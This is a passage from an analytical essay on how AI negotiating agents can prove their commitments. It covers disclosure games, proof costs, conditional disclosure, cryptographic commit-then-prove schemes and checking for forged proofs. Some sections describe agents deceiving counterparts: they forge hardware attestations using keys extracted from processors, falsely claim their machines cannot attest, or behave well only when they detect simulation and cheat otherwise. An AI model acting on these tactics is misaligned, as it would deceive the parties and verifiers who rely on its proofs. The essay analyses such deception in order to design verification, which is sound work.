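So far, every sender has known that it would gain by appearing more committed. But some receivers may prefer a flexible partner, for example because they expect to renegotiate a long contract. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) studies risk-averse firms that do not know what their audience wants.

Suppose a sender of strength s is equally likely to meet a receiver that rewards strength, paying 5 + 2s, or one that rewards flexibility, paying 7 − 2s. A sender that proves its strength gets 6 units on average, whatever that strength is. But a sender with a strength of 1 will get either 7 or 5, while one with a strength of 0.5 will always get 6. If very strong and very weak senders stay silent in equal numbers, either kind of receiver will estimate a silent sender's strength at 0.5 and pay 6. A sender that dislikes risk therefore prefers silence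 if its strength is close to either extreme.

Uncertainty about the audience does not by itself stop unraveling. Bond and Zeng explain in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that senders that care only about their average payoff can be ranked by how much they expect to gain from disclosure, so the unraveling argument still applies. An AI agent built to maximize its expected return would therefore have no reason to stay silent because of this uncertainty, though one whose owner had told it to avoid large losses might. Bond and Zeng cite a study of business schools that fits their prediction. The top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and those in the middle were the most likely.

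Strong senders may also stay silent because disclosure would make them look weak, as in the earlier example where nobody shows a certificate of quality. Harbaugh and To describe equilibria with countersignaling, in which middling senders show the certificate while the best rely on the receiver's own rough signal of their quality.

In the case of commitments, the certificate might prove that the sender's strength is at least 0.4, while the receiver has also heard something about the sender's past bargains. In Harbaugh and To's version, the chance of a favorable signal is the cube of the sender's strength, so the signal is particularly good at identifying the strongest senders. Senders between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate, and those above 0.87 do not. After a favorable signal, the receiver should estimate a silent sender's strength at about 0.90 and a certified sender's at about 0.71.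 After an unfavorable signal, the estimates are about 0.24 and 0.60. Silence can therefore indicate strength or weakness, depending on what else the receiver knows.

There is also an equilibrium in which every sender that can show the certificate does so. Harbaugh and To find that disclosure can become the only equilibrium if the initial opinion of the sender is low enough, the standard is raised, or a second certificate is added. Senders can also avoid seeming too eager if someone else discloses for them. For example, a cloud company could publish attestations for all the agents it hosts, so that the agents would not have chosen to show them.

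### Computing costs for AI agents

The main resource an AI agent needs to produce a proof may be computing time. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's private contents. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is the bottleneck.

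The time needed to produce a proof varies by system. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a small piece of text) from a 7-billion-parameter model. It also cites an estimate that another system would take 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. An agent that has to answer within an hour can't use a proof that takes 18 days, so in that bargain it is in the same position as an agent with no evidence.

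Newer methods are much faster at some tasks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a model was trained, reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving took only 8.3 times as long for the largest model as for the smallest, although the largest had 104 times as many parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a lighter method with an established system that takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The lighter method records a commitment to the run in 5.8 milliseconds and then proves only the values along a path through the network. Its proofs are larger, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes.

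Whether these costs excuse silence depends on what the bargain is worth. If computing time costs $3 an hour, the slow proof, which takes 18 days, costs about $1,300, and the fast one, which takes 130.6 seconds, costs about 11 cents. If each unit in the graded game were worth $1,000, the slow proof would cost 1.3 units, and no sender would buy it. The fast proof would cost almost nothing, so silence would be nearly as damaging as if proof were free. If each unit were worth only $1, the fast proof would cost 0.11 units, and senders with strengths below 0.11 would stay silent.

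An agent's design also affects how good an excuse it has for not providing a proof. An agent whose refusal depends on a large network may need these slow proofs, but one with a short program that enforces the refusal can use attestation, which takes a fraction of a second. A receiver that knows an agent uses such a program on suitable hardware should not accept the amount of computation required as an excuse.

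Other costs are harder to observe. A proof might expose an agent's strategy, or the receiver might have to spend time checking the proof. *Random Disclosure Costs* shows that when such costs vary enough, more variation leads to less disclosure, even if the average cost stays the same.

### Missing hardware and older systems

Some agents have no way to prove their commitments. An agent may run on a processor without a protected environment, or its developers may have deployed it before receivers began to ask for attestations. If nobody could have provided a proof, as with the ERC-8004 registry that was not yet live in May 2026, receivers can learn nothing about an agent from its lack of one.

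Flexible agents can also claim that their machines do not support attestation, so the receiver can't rely on this claim unless it can check it. Suppose 100 agents use new machines that can attest, 100 use old machines that cannot, and half of each group are committed. If the receiver can't tell which machine an agent is using, only 50 of the 150 silent agents are committed, so it resists them all. The 50 committed agents on old machines then end up in conflict.

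If the receiver can see which machine an agent uses, it can resist silent agents on new machines, because they must be flexible, and accept the demands of those on old machines, because half of them are committed. But this gives flexible agents a reason to move to old machines. If 25 of them move, the receiver will still accept, because the 50 committed agents are 40 percent of the 125 on old machines. If one more moves, the receiver will resist that group too. A missing feature is therefore a better excuse if the agent could not have chosen to be without it. A record showing that the owner bought the machine years before the bargain would help, while a recent switch to older hardware should make the receiver suspicious.

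### As proof becomes standard

A receiver's beliefs about the available evidence can matter more than how much evidence a particular agent has. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that a receiver that expects senders to have more evidence responds less favorably to every message they could send. The result applies when the receiver's response can vary by degrees, and in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. It holds even when evidence comes in many pieces and some of it is unfavorable. Rappoport relates it to a finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence, apparently because they expect prosecutors to have more to show.

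An older agent could therefore lose bargaining power without changing, because once receivers learn that most agents can attest, they will think a silent one is more likely to be hiding something. In the graded game, a sender with no evidence gets about 5.83 units when receivers think half of senders have evidence, and about 5.48 when they think 90 percent do. Rappoport also shows that senders do better if receivers think they may be honest types that always reveal whatever evidence they have. Developers could use this by building agents that automatically disclose all their evidence, provided receivers can learn that they do.

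Proof tools can also become more valuable to the remaining senders as more senders buy them. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 13*, show that a seller gains from learning its product's quality when disclosure is voluntary, because it can reveal good results and hide bad ones. A sender gains in the same way when it buys a proof tool before it knows how strong its commitment will be. In the graded game, the tool is worth 0.25 units when nobody else has one, 0.34 when half of senders do, and 0.58 when 90 percent do. At a price of 0.3 units, nobody will buy the first one, but once about 32 percent of senders have the tool, the rest will want it too. As with spending on individual proofs, senders as a group gain nothing from buying the tool, because their average payoff before costs remains 6.

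Committed agents that still have no proof can lose less by asking for less, if their owners allow for the lack of proof when they set the demand. With a prior of 0.5, if half of committed agents could prove their commitments, the posterior after silence would be one-third, and the receiver would accept unproven demands only up to about 6.67. If 90 percent could, the limit would be about 5.45. An older agent with fixed instructions to insist on 7 cannot make this adjustment and will keep getting nothing until someone updates it.

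## Proofs that reveal too much

An agent that shows its source code to prove it will refuse less than 7 units may also reveal what its owner would pay in other deals, or which inputs make it fail. A committed agent may stay silent to protect this information. Unlike the computing time a proof takes, the harm from revealing this information depends on what the receiver does with it, and may disappear if the receiver can bind itself not to misuse what it learns.

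### A strong country with a weak point

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) give an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight and the winner takes the whole territory. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Suppose it wins with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and will refuse any smaller share, while a weak one expects 0.3 and will refuse anything below that.

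Country 1 has two sensible offers. If it offers 0.6, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.3, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 0.7, but a strong one fights and country 1 expects only 0.2. If q is the probability that country 2 is strong, the low offer is better when

0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q > 0.4, that is, when q < 0.6.

Below that prior, war breaks out whenever country 2 is strong, and each war wastes 0.2.

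Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also find a weak point in its defenses. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places. It will not attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know which place to attack. Suppose that in a successful attack, country 1 gains 0.15 and country 2 loses 0.2. If country 2 is strong and admits the inspectors, it gets an offer of 0.6 but then loses 0.2 to the attack, ending up with 0.4. If it stays silent and fights, it expects 0.6.

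So a strong country 2 stays silent, and war follows. Country 1 learns nothing from the silence, because strong and weak countries both refuse inspection. It makes the low offer only because strong opponents are too rare to justify the high one.

### From strength to commitment

The private information in this example is strength, not a commitment. A strong country refuses 0.3 because it expects more from fighting, and it would take 0.61 if that were the best offer. But proof of strength, like proof of commitment, convinces the other side that a low offer will fail.

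The two kinds of agent lose different amounts by staying silent. The strong country expects 0.6 from war, which is exactly what country 1 would offer after an inspection, so even slight harm from the inspection is enough to keep it silent. A committed sender that would otherwise meet resistance will accept any harm below 7 units from a proof, just as it would give up any amount below 7 to obtain one.

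Suppose 30 of 100 senders are committed, and each can prove its commitment only by showing all of its code. Exposing the code would make 10 of them lose 3 units each in later dealings, and the other 20 lose 8 each. The first 10 show their code and end up with 4 units each. The other 20 stay silent. They are only 22 percent of the silent senders, so the receiver resists and they get nothing.

A sender that can choose whether to commit will tolerate much less exposure. It can get 5 units by staying flexible, so it gains from a provable commitment worth 7 only if the proof does less than 2 units of harm.

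### Revealing only to an agent that is bound

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other side has bound itself in a specified way. In the war example, country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1 had bound itself to give a strong country 0.7 and never attack the weak point. A strong country 2 would then get 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 would get 0.3 instead of 0.2.

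In the model, each agent submits a device with two rules, one that chooses the agent's action and one that decides which agents will learn its private information. Both rules can depend on the devices that the other agents submit. In the basic version, each agent is expected to submit a particular device. If everyone does, they all reveal their information and carry out an agreed plan. If one agent submits something else, the others tell it nothing and punish it. The devices check only which devices the others have submitted, so none has to wait for another's decision.

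DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the published version of the paper, prove a folk theorem for these games. A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Here an outcome must meet two conditions:

- Some joint plan, possibly using a random signal that all agents can see, produces the outcome.
- Each agent, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as they could while keeping their own information from it.

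An outcome is an equilibrium if and only if it meets both conditions. The peaceful agreement meets them, even though a weak country 2 would like to pass for a strong one and receive 0.7. An earlier theorem by Forges covers agents who cannot verify each other's information, so it excludes any outcome in which an agent would gain by lying about itself.

The second condition explains why punishers must keep their information private. Suppose country 1 could see the weak point first and then back out. It would expect 0.2 from the war and another 0.15 from the attack. The total of 0.35 is more than the 0.3 it gets from the agreement, so the threat of war would no longer deter it from backing out. If country 2 reveals nothing until country 1 is bound, backing out leaves country 1 with only 0.2. When there are more than two agents, the punishers still share information with one another, because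 they may need it to coordinate.

Conditional disclosure can help even when nobody has a weakness to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider two firms that bid for a prize and must pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each firm's private value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium neither firm reveals its value, and a firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects to gain 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms could reveal their values and agree that the one with the higher value bids a token amount and the other bids nothing. The same firm would then expect to gain almost 0.64.

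Clifton argues that because agents with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium available, they would fail to disclose conditionally only if doing so were infeasible. That seems too strong. The original outcome, which includes wars, also meets both conditions of the theorem, so the agents could remain stuck in it. Clifton acknowledges this possibility in general but considers it unlikely.

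The two sides may also disagree about the terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton's peaceful outcome gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak. If 30 percent of such countries are strong, country 1 averages 0.51, compared with 0.55 from making low offers and sometimes fighting. Country 1 would have reason to hold out for an agreement that gives weak countries only 0.3, which would raise its average to 0.58 and leave no country worse off than without an agreement.

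### A program that reveals conditionally

Devices that recognize only each other are as fragile as programs that compare source code word for word. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that responds to what the other program does. It simulates the other program to check whether it would reveal its information and keep to the plan. If so, it does the same, and otherwise it punishes the other program.

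To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each run has a small probability, ε, of revealing its information and cooperating without checking. One simulation can start several others, so if each stopped at random independently, some might never stop. The programs instead use a shared random number at each level of simulation, which makes all the copies at that level skip their checks together. The programs cannot detect which level they are on, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real interaction.

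The unconditional runs give a cheat an occasional opportunity. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a cheat can gain at most

ū × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff any agent can get in the game. This is about 23 percent of ū if ε is one in ten, and about 2 percent if ε is one in 100. But a smaller ε makes the programs run for longer. Two copies are sure to finish only when they skip their checks at two levels in a row, which takes about 110 levels on average when ε is one in ten and about 10,100 when it is one in 100.

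The formula limits the cheat's gain but not the victim's loss. If ε is one in 100, a country using this program has about a 1 percent chance of revealing its weak point to an opponent that has promised nothing, which may be too great a risk if the weakness could destroy the country.

### What the agents must be able to verify

Conditional disclosure needs more verification than an ordinary proof of commitment. The sender must know that the receiver's promise is binding and covers every harmful use of the information. The receiver must know that the information is true. Both must also know that the code they have read is the code that will run. Attestation partly solves this last problem.

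Another problem is that an agent that reads source code may find the private information in it before any condition has taken effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two solutions. Developers could keep an agent's strategy in a separate module from its private information and show only the strategy. Or the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what both sides' devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

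*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies a similar idea to the sale of inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but the buyer can then use it without paying. In the paper's model, both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware used for attestation. The buyer's agent can examine the whole invention there, but the buyer receives it only if the agents agree on a price. If the invention is worth more than the hardware can safely protect, the inventor can still do better by revealing part of it than by revealing nothing. The agents may make mistakes, but a cap on what the buyer's agent can spend and a minimum price for the seller's agent preserve most of the gains.

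A negotiator could use the same arrangement to prove a commitment. The receiver's inspector would examine the sender's entire code inside the protected environment and send out one word, "bound" or "flexible". In the earlier example with 100 senders, all 30 committed senders could prove their commitment without exposing anything else, and the 20 conflicts would be avoided. A sender could no longer cite the risk of exposure to justify refusing inspection, unless it had reason to distrust the hardware or the inspector.

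The two sides also need compatible systems. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that agents may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code, and that their ways of implementing commitments may not work together. DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly warn that if a neural network's commitments are implicit in its weights, agents from different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. They wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system or human institution had the transparency and commitment ability that their model requires.

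### Showing only the relevant part

A sender can sometimes avoid needing a promise by revealing less. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that if country 2 could prove its strength without showing its weak point, the ordinary unraveling argument would apply to strength alone, and only weak countries would stay silent. Similarly, an AI agent could show the short program that blocks low offers and keep its other code private.

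This protects the sender only if the useful information does not also reveal the harmful information. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village whose warriors camp on a mountain. The higher the camp, the tougher the warriors, so evidence of their strength is also evidence of their location. The village wants attacking paratroopers to land far up the mountain, away from its homes. Revealing a low camp would bring the attackers closer. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, only villages with a strength above about 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, reveal their position. The others stay silent, and some of them fight wars that both sides could have avoided.

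Separating the two kinds of information may also be technically difficult. A large neural network may have no distinct part that handles refusals. Even if an agent has such a part, the code it keeps private could contain an override, so an agent that keeps more private is harder to believe.

### Committing to a hidden rule

Cryptography can reduce this conflict by letting a sender prove something about code without showing it. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, study sellers and other organizers who want to bind themselves to a rule without publishing it. One traditional solution is to leave the rule with a trusted third party. Goethe tried this to find out how much a publisher would pay for his work. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price, but the lawyer told the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount.

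Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a procedure called commit-then-prove. The organizer first publishes a sealed version of the rule, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the rule has certain properties and reveals nothing else about it. The other side then makes its choice, and the organizer announces the result with a second proof that it follows from the sealed rule. Cryptographers call the sealed version a commitment, but it only prevents the organizer from changing the rule later and does not force anyone to follow it.

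In the simplest example, a seller seals a price that must be a whole number of dollars from 0 to 7. The seller chooses 6, which is 110 in binary. Everyone knows two numbers, g and h. For each binary digit, the seller picks a secret random exponent and raises g to that power if the digit is 0, or h if it is 1. The seller then publishes only the remainder after dividing the result by a very large prime. These remainders look random, so the buyer cannot tell which digits are 1s. To pass off a 0 as a 1 later, the seller would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible for ordinary computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve it, but other methods of sealing rely on different problems.

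If the buyer then says the item is worth $4, the seller has to prove that the price is at least $5. In binary, 5, 6 and 7 are 101, 110 and 111, the only three-digit numbers that begin with 1 and have at least one more 1. The seller proves that the sealed price fits this description without showing which of the last two digits is a 1. The buyer learns that the price is $5, $6 or $7, and there is no sale. If the buyer had said $6 or more, the seller would have opened the seal and sold the item for $6.

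A sender in the demand game could seal its entire program and prove only that the program refuses less than 7 units. The receiver would still learn the proven property, the result of the bargain, and anything it could infer from them.

The sender's choice of what to prove also reveals information, even if cryptography hides the program, because the receiver can see that the sender did not prove more. A sender whose program would accept 6 cannot prove a minimum of 7. It could prove a minimum of 5.5 to hide the exact figure, but a skeptical receiver would assume that 5.5 was the true minimum.

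The method also has practical limits. The second proof exposes an organizer that breaks its own rule, but a sender that will never meet the receiver again may not mind exposure if it gets 5 units instead of nothing. The receiver would still need some enforcement, such as a contract that divides the units only when it receives a valid proof. The sender must also state the property formally and prove it. That is easy for a short program that blocks low offers, but nobody may know how to prove that a large neural network will refuse them in every situation.

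### When the receiver sets the terms

None of these remedies gives a sender a reason to reveal its information if the receiver would take the whole benefit. In the war example, a strong country 2 would gain nothing from an ordinary inspection, even if it had no weak point, because country 1 would offer it 0.6, which is what country 2 expects from war.

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies this situation in general. Its main example is a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before the seller sets a price. Suppose the value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the product costs the seller nothing. If all buyers stay silent, the seller charges $50 and half of them buy, so buyers gain $12.50 on average. If every buyer proves their exact value, the seller charges them that amount and they gain nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria,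 even though proof is free and everyone knows that buyers have it.

Buyers can do better by revealing only a range. Those with values from $50 to $100 could prove only that their value is in that range, those with values from $25 to $50 could do the same for theirs, and so on downward. The seller's best price for each group is the bottom of its range, so everyone buys. Buyers then gain about $16.67 on average, and the seller's average revenue rises from $25 to about $33.33. The seller still uses the skeptical inference, which here means responding to an unexpected statement by assuming the highest value consistent with it, the worst case for the buyer.

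Ali and colleagues prove that disclosure in such settings can produce almost any average payoffs the two sides could get if someone chose in advance what the seller would learn about each buyer. They assume that a sender never gains by revealing itself completely, that every message has a worst-case type, that small changes in the receiver's beliefs need not change its response much, and that there is a continuous range of types. The result can fail when there are only two types, as in the war example, so it does not describe every possible outcome there.

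A bargainer that will refuse less than 7 units may or may not face this problem, depending on why it refuses. Suppose the receiver makes a single offer to divide 10 units, and 70 of 100 senders will accept 5. The other 30 have an outside offer worth 7 and will refuse anything less. The receiver offers a silent sender 5, because that earns the receiver 3.5 units on average, compared with 3 from offering 7. A sender that proved it had the outside offer would be offered exactly 7, which it could get anyway, so it has no reason to prove it. But a sender with no outside offer that had used a bond to commit itself to refusing less than 7 would get 7 instead of nothing, so it would still want to prove its commitment.

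The receiver can encourage proof by giving up part of the gain. If it commits to offering 7.5 units to anyone who proves an outside offer of 7, all 30 senders with that offer have a reason to prove it. The receiver then keeps 2.5 units from each of them and 5 from each of the others, which raises its average from 3.5 to 4.25.

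## Forged proofs and the cost of checking

So far, the receiver could inspect a proof without effort, and in most of the examples nobody could forge one. If some flexible agents can produce a convincing fake, the receiver has to consider how common fakes are when judging each proof.

### How much forgery a proof can survive

Suppose 10 of every 100 senders are committed, and all 10 offer genuine proof. Of the 90 flexible senders, a share f can fake the proof and do so. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sender with a proof is really committed is

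0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f).

The receiver accepts if this is at least 0.4, so f can be at most one in six. That allows 15 forgers, since 10 is exactly 40 percent of 25. As with hidden overrides, a 16th forger would lead the receiver to resist everyone who shows a proof.

For any prior p and acceptance threshold t, the limit is

f ≤ p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t).

The rarer commitment is, the more secure the proof must be. With a prior of 0.01, a demand for 7 units fails if more than one flexible agent in 66 can forge. Larger demands also require more secure proof. With a prior of 0.1, a demand for 9 units fails if more than one flexible agent in 36 can forge, while a demand for 6 fails only if more than four in nine can. A sender whose proof is somewhat doubtful may therefore do better by asking for less.

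An agent that can forge a proof may still choose not to. A successful forgery raises a flexible sender's payoff from 5 to 7, so nobody will forge if producing the forgery uses up more than 2 units of payoff.

Cheaper forgery mostly harms honest senders. Suppose the prior is 0.1 and any flexible agent can buy a forgery for 0.5 units. If the receiver accepted every proof, every flexible agent would buy one. In equilibrium, one in six does. This puts the receiver exactly at its threshold, and it accepts only a quarter of the proofs it sees. A forger gains 2 units when its proof is accepted, so on average it breaks even. A committed sender averages 1.75 units, compared with 7 if its proof were always accepted.

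### How secure is hardware attestation?

Attestation depends on keeping a signing key inside the processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers, and an attacker could use them to sign false reports that pass verification. The attack required physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2026) defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50, again with physical access. Both manufacturers consider physical attacks outside the scope of these protections.

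The need for physical access is less reassuring in a bargain than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mainly worries about outsiders and the cloud company, but a receiver worries about the sender, who may own the machine. An attestation from a data center the sender cannot enter is therefore better evidence than the same attestation from the sender's own server. The receiver needs a way to tell the two attestations apart, because a valid signature does not by itself show who has access to the hardware.

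The cost of forging also matters less if the forger can reuse the key. If $1,000 were the full cost, forging for a single bargain would pay only if each unit were worth more than $500. If the forger used the key in 100 bargains, that threshold would fall to $5. The true cost is higher because the work takes skill and time, and a manufacturer can revoke a key it discovers was stolen. But a receiver in a high-value bargain should not assume that few agents can forge just because few have done so in low-value ones.

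### Paying to check

Now suppose a check detects every forgery but costs the receiver 0.2 units. The prior probability that the sender is committed is 0.5, every committed sender offers genuine proof, and any flexible sender can forge proof at no cost. Verifying a signature takes a fraction of a second, so most of the cost of checking might come from auditing the program or finding out who controls the machine.

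Let g be the share of offered proofs that are genuine. Accepting without a check gives the receiver 3 units. If it checks, it accepts genuine proofs and resists fakes, so it expects

3g + 5(1 − g) − 0.2.

The receiver does equally well by checking proofs or accepting them unchecked when g, the share of proofs that are genuine, is 0.9. The receiver should check every proof if the share is lower and none if it is higher. With 50 committed senders in every 100, a genuine share of 90 percent means between five and six fakes, or one for every nine flexible senders.

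How often the receiver checks depends on what a forger loses when caught. Suppose a caught forger loses 1 unit and then settles for an equal split, ending up with 4. If the receiver checks with probability x, faking earns 7(1 − x) + 4x on average, which equals the 5 units from honesty when x is two-thirds. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the receiver always checked, nobody would fake and the checks would waste money. If it never checked, everyone would fake.

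A harsher penalty does not reduce the number of fakes in this equilibrium. With a penalty of 8 units, the receiver needs to check only one proof in five, but one flexible agent in nine still fakes, because at that share a check is just worth its cost. Lowering the cost of a check reduces faking. If a check cost 0.02 units, only one flexible agent in 99 would fake.

With no penalty, a forger who is caught still gets 5 units, so any chance of escaping a check makes faking worthwhile. The receiver must therefore check every time. Flexible agents then neither gain nor lose by faking, so anywhere from one in nine of them to all of them may do it. The receiver averages between 3.8 and 3.89 units, compared with 4 if proofs were perfect and inspecting them didn't reduce its payoff, and 3 if it had only claims to rely on.

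The receiver can improve on this in two ways. First, if it can bind itself to check slightly more than two-thirds of proofs when the penalty is 1 unit, no flexible agent will fake, and the receiver's average payoff rises to about 3.93. The promise must be binding because the receiver would rather skip the checks once the fakes disappear. Second, the sender could deposit the penalty in advance, and the receiver could collect it after exposing a forgery. Catching a fake would then be worth 3 units instead of 2, and the share of flexible agents that fake would fall from one in 9 to one in 14. Someone else would have to judge whether the proof was forged, since the receiver would profit from a false accusation.

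### Why a receiver that is certain does not look

In the checking game, half of the senders are committed whatever the receiver does, but checking works differently when each sender decides whether to bind itself. Suppose binding lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1 and checking lowers the receiver's by 0.2. A receiver that was certain the sender had bound itself would not check, so the sender could skip the binding, just as it could in Bagwell's game with noisy signals.

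Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace both problems to one cause. In an equilibrium without randomization, the follower (the player that moves second) already knows what the leader has done, so information about the leader's action is worth nothing to it. If the follower can ignore the information, it will, and the leader then has no reason to act for the follower's benefit.

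They illustrate this with two firms that choose how much to produce. The leader can produce the ordinary quantity, C, or a larger one, L, and the follower can produce C or a smaller quantity, F. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays F |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays C | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader plays L | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower cannot see the leader's choice, both play C and earn 6. If the follower always sees it, the leader plays L, the follower responds with F, and the leader earns 7. In a third case, the follower sees the choice with a probability that both firms know, but the leader cannot tell whether its choice has been seen. The leader plays C if this probability is at most two-thirds and L if it is at least three-quarters. In both ranges, seeing the choice doesn't change the follower's earnings, because a follower that doesn't see it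 guesses correctly. Between those limits, the leader randomizes, playing C one time in three. A follower that sees the choice then averages 3.33 instead of 2.67, so only in this range would it pay to look.

Van Damme and Hurkens also use randomization to restore the value of commitment. In the demand game, when a check costs 0.2 units, one equilibrium has the sender binding itself 90 percent of the time and the receiver checking one claim in 20 and accepting the rest. A bound sender earns 6.9 units after its costs. An unbound sender earns the same on average, because it gets 7 units the 95 percent of the time it isn't checked and 5 when it is. These rare checks preserve almost the full benefit of commitment, as long as a check costs no more than 1.2 units. Above that, the receiver would rather resist than check or accept blindly.

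The game has other equilibria, including the one in which no sender binds itself, so theorists have argued about which to expect. van Damme and Hurkens propose a method of selecting equilibria that favors the one close to the outcome under perfect observation. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Oechssler and Schlag modeled players that learn or evolve and found that almost all the processes they considered led to the outcome without a first-mover advantage.

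### When nobody has a reason to randomize

Randomization cannot restore the value of commitment in every game. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which two sides spend money to win a prize. Suppose two lobbies are fighting over a law worth 12 to the first and 8 to the second, and each lobby's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If they spend at the same time, the first spends 2.88, the second spends 1.92, and the first nets 4.32 on average. If the first lobby spends early and the second sees the amount, the first spends 4.5. This discourages the second, which spends only 1.5, and the first lobby's average net gain rises to 4.5.

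If the second lobby must pay even a tiny fee to see that spending, the advantage disappears. Unpredictable spending would restore it by giving the rival a reason to look, but the first lobby won't vary its spending, because for any given expectation about what the rival will do, one level is best. The rival works this out and never pays, so the two go back to spending 2.88 and 1.92. Morgan and Várdy prove that no other equilibrium exists, even with randomization.

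They find the opposite when the follower can observe results instead of effort. In a long jump, the second athlete can't deduce the first one's distance even from knowing exactly how hard the first one tried, because distance depends partly on luck. It is therefore worth paying a small fee to see the distance, and if the fee is low enough, the first athlete's commitment keeps its full value. Similarly, a receiver in a bargain may learn something from the balance in a sender's escrow account that it couldn't work out from the sender's incentives alone.

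The result for contests may also depend on observation being all or nothing. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy. When the leader is the side more likely to win, there is an equilibrium in which the leader randomizes, the follower buys an imperfect signal, and the leader earns more than it would if observation were free and perfect.

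*The Fragility of Commitment*, a later paper by Morgan and Várdy, extends the negative result to standard models of competition between firms, but also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. The demand game shows why. If senders that mean to bind themselves fail at least one time in ten, a receiver that accepts without checking loses 2 units each time they fail, so a check that costs 0.2 units is worth making. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think that some uncertainty of this kind is almost always present, because real followers doubt the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. They conclude that the results against commitment are also fragile. For AI agents, this suggests that a receiver's doubts can help a sender that has really bound itself, because a receiver with no doubts would never check its proof.

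### Noisy commitments in the laboratory

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which students in Berlin played a game much like Bagwell's. The first mover chose between a commitment move and an ordinary one. If the second mover gave in to the commitment move, the first mover earned 4.80 German marks and the second 2.40. If both played the ordinary move, they earned 3.20 and 4.80. The second mover got a signal of the first mover's choice that was right 100, 99 or 90 percent of the time. To create the errors, players drew numbered chips, and the experimenters wrote the resulting signal on a sealed envelope that held the first mover's real choice.

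Bagwell's equilibrium without randomization predicts that any noise will make first movers abandon the commitment move. But with 1 percent noise, 13 of 20 first movers chose it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, 7 of 20 chose it in the first round and 14 of 20 in the fifth. In a separate ten-round session at that noise level, 9 of 11 chose it in each of the last three rounds.

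The second movers made this possible by treating the signal as if it were the action. Bagwell's equilibrium requires them to ignore the signal and always play the ordinary move. After a signal of commitment, they played it in only 16 of 212 cases. Second movers resisted a commitment they could see perfectly at least as often, about 10 percent of the time.

Oddly, commitment was most common with 1 percent noise. With perfect signals, the number of first movers who chose it fell from 17 of 20 to 14, which the experimenters attributed mainly to boredom. The experiment is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction but weaker evidence for the alternative equilibrium, because the two predictions differ in how players respond to a signal that the first mover has not committed, and few players received one.

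Morgan and Várdy ran a similar test with observation costs in 2004. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary, first movers kept their advantage when observation was cheap and lost it when it was expensive. This fits the demand game, where commitment can survive a check that costs 0.2 units but not one that costs more than 1.2.

### Errors and lies

A noisy signal and a forged proof can both mislead the receiver, but the remedies differ. Noise causes mistakes at a rate that doesn't depend on what the sender wants, while forgery causes mistakes only in the sender's favor, and more of them when the sender has more to gain.

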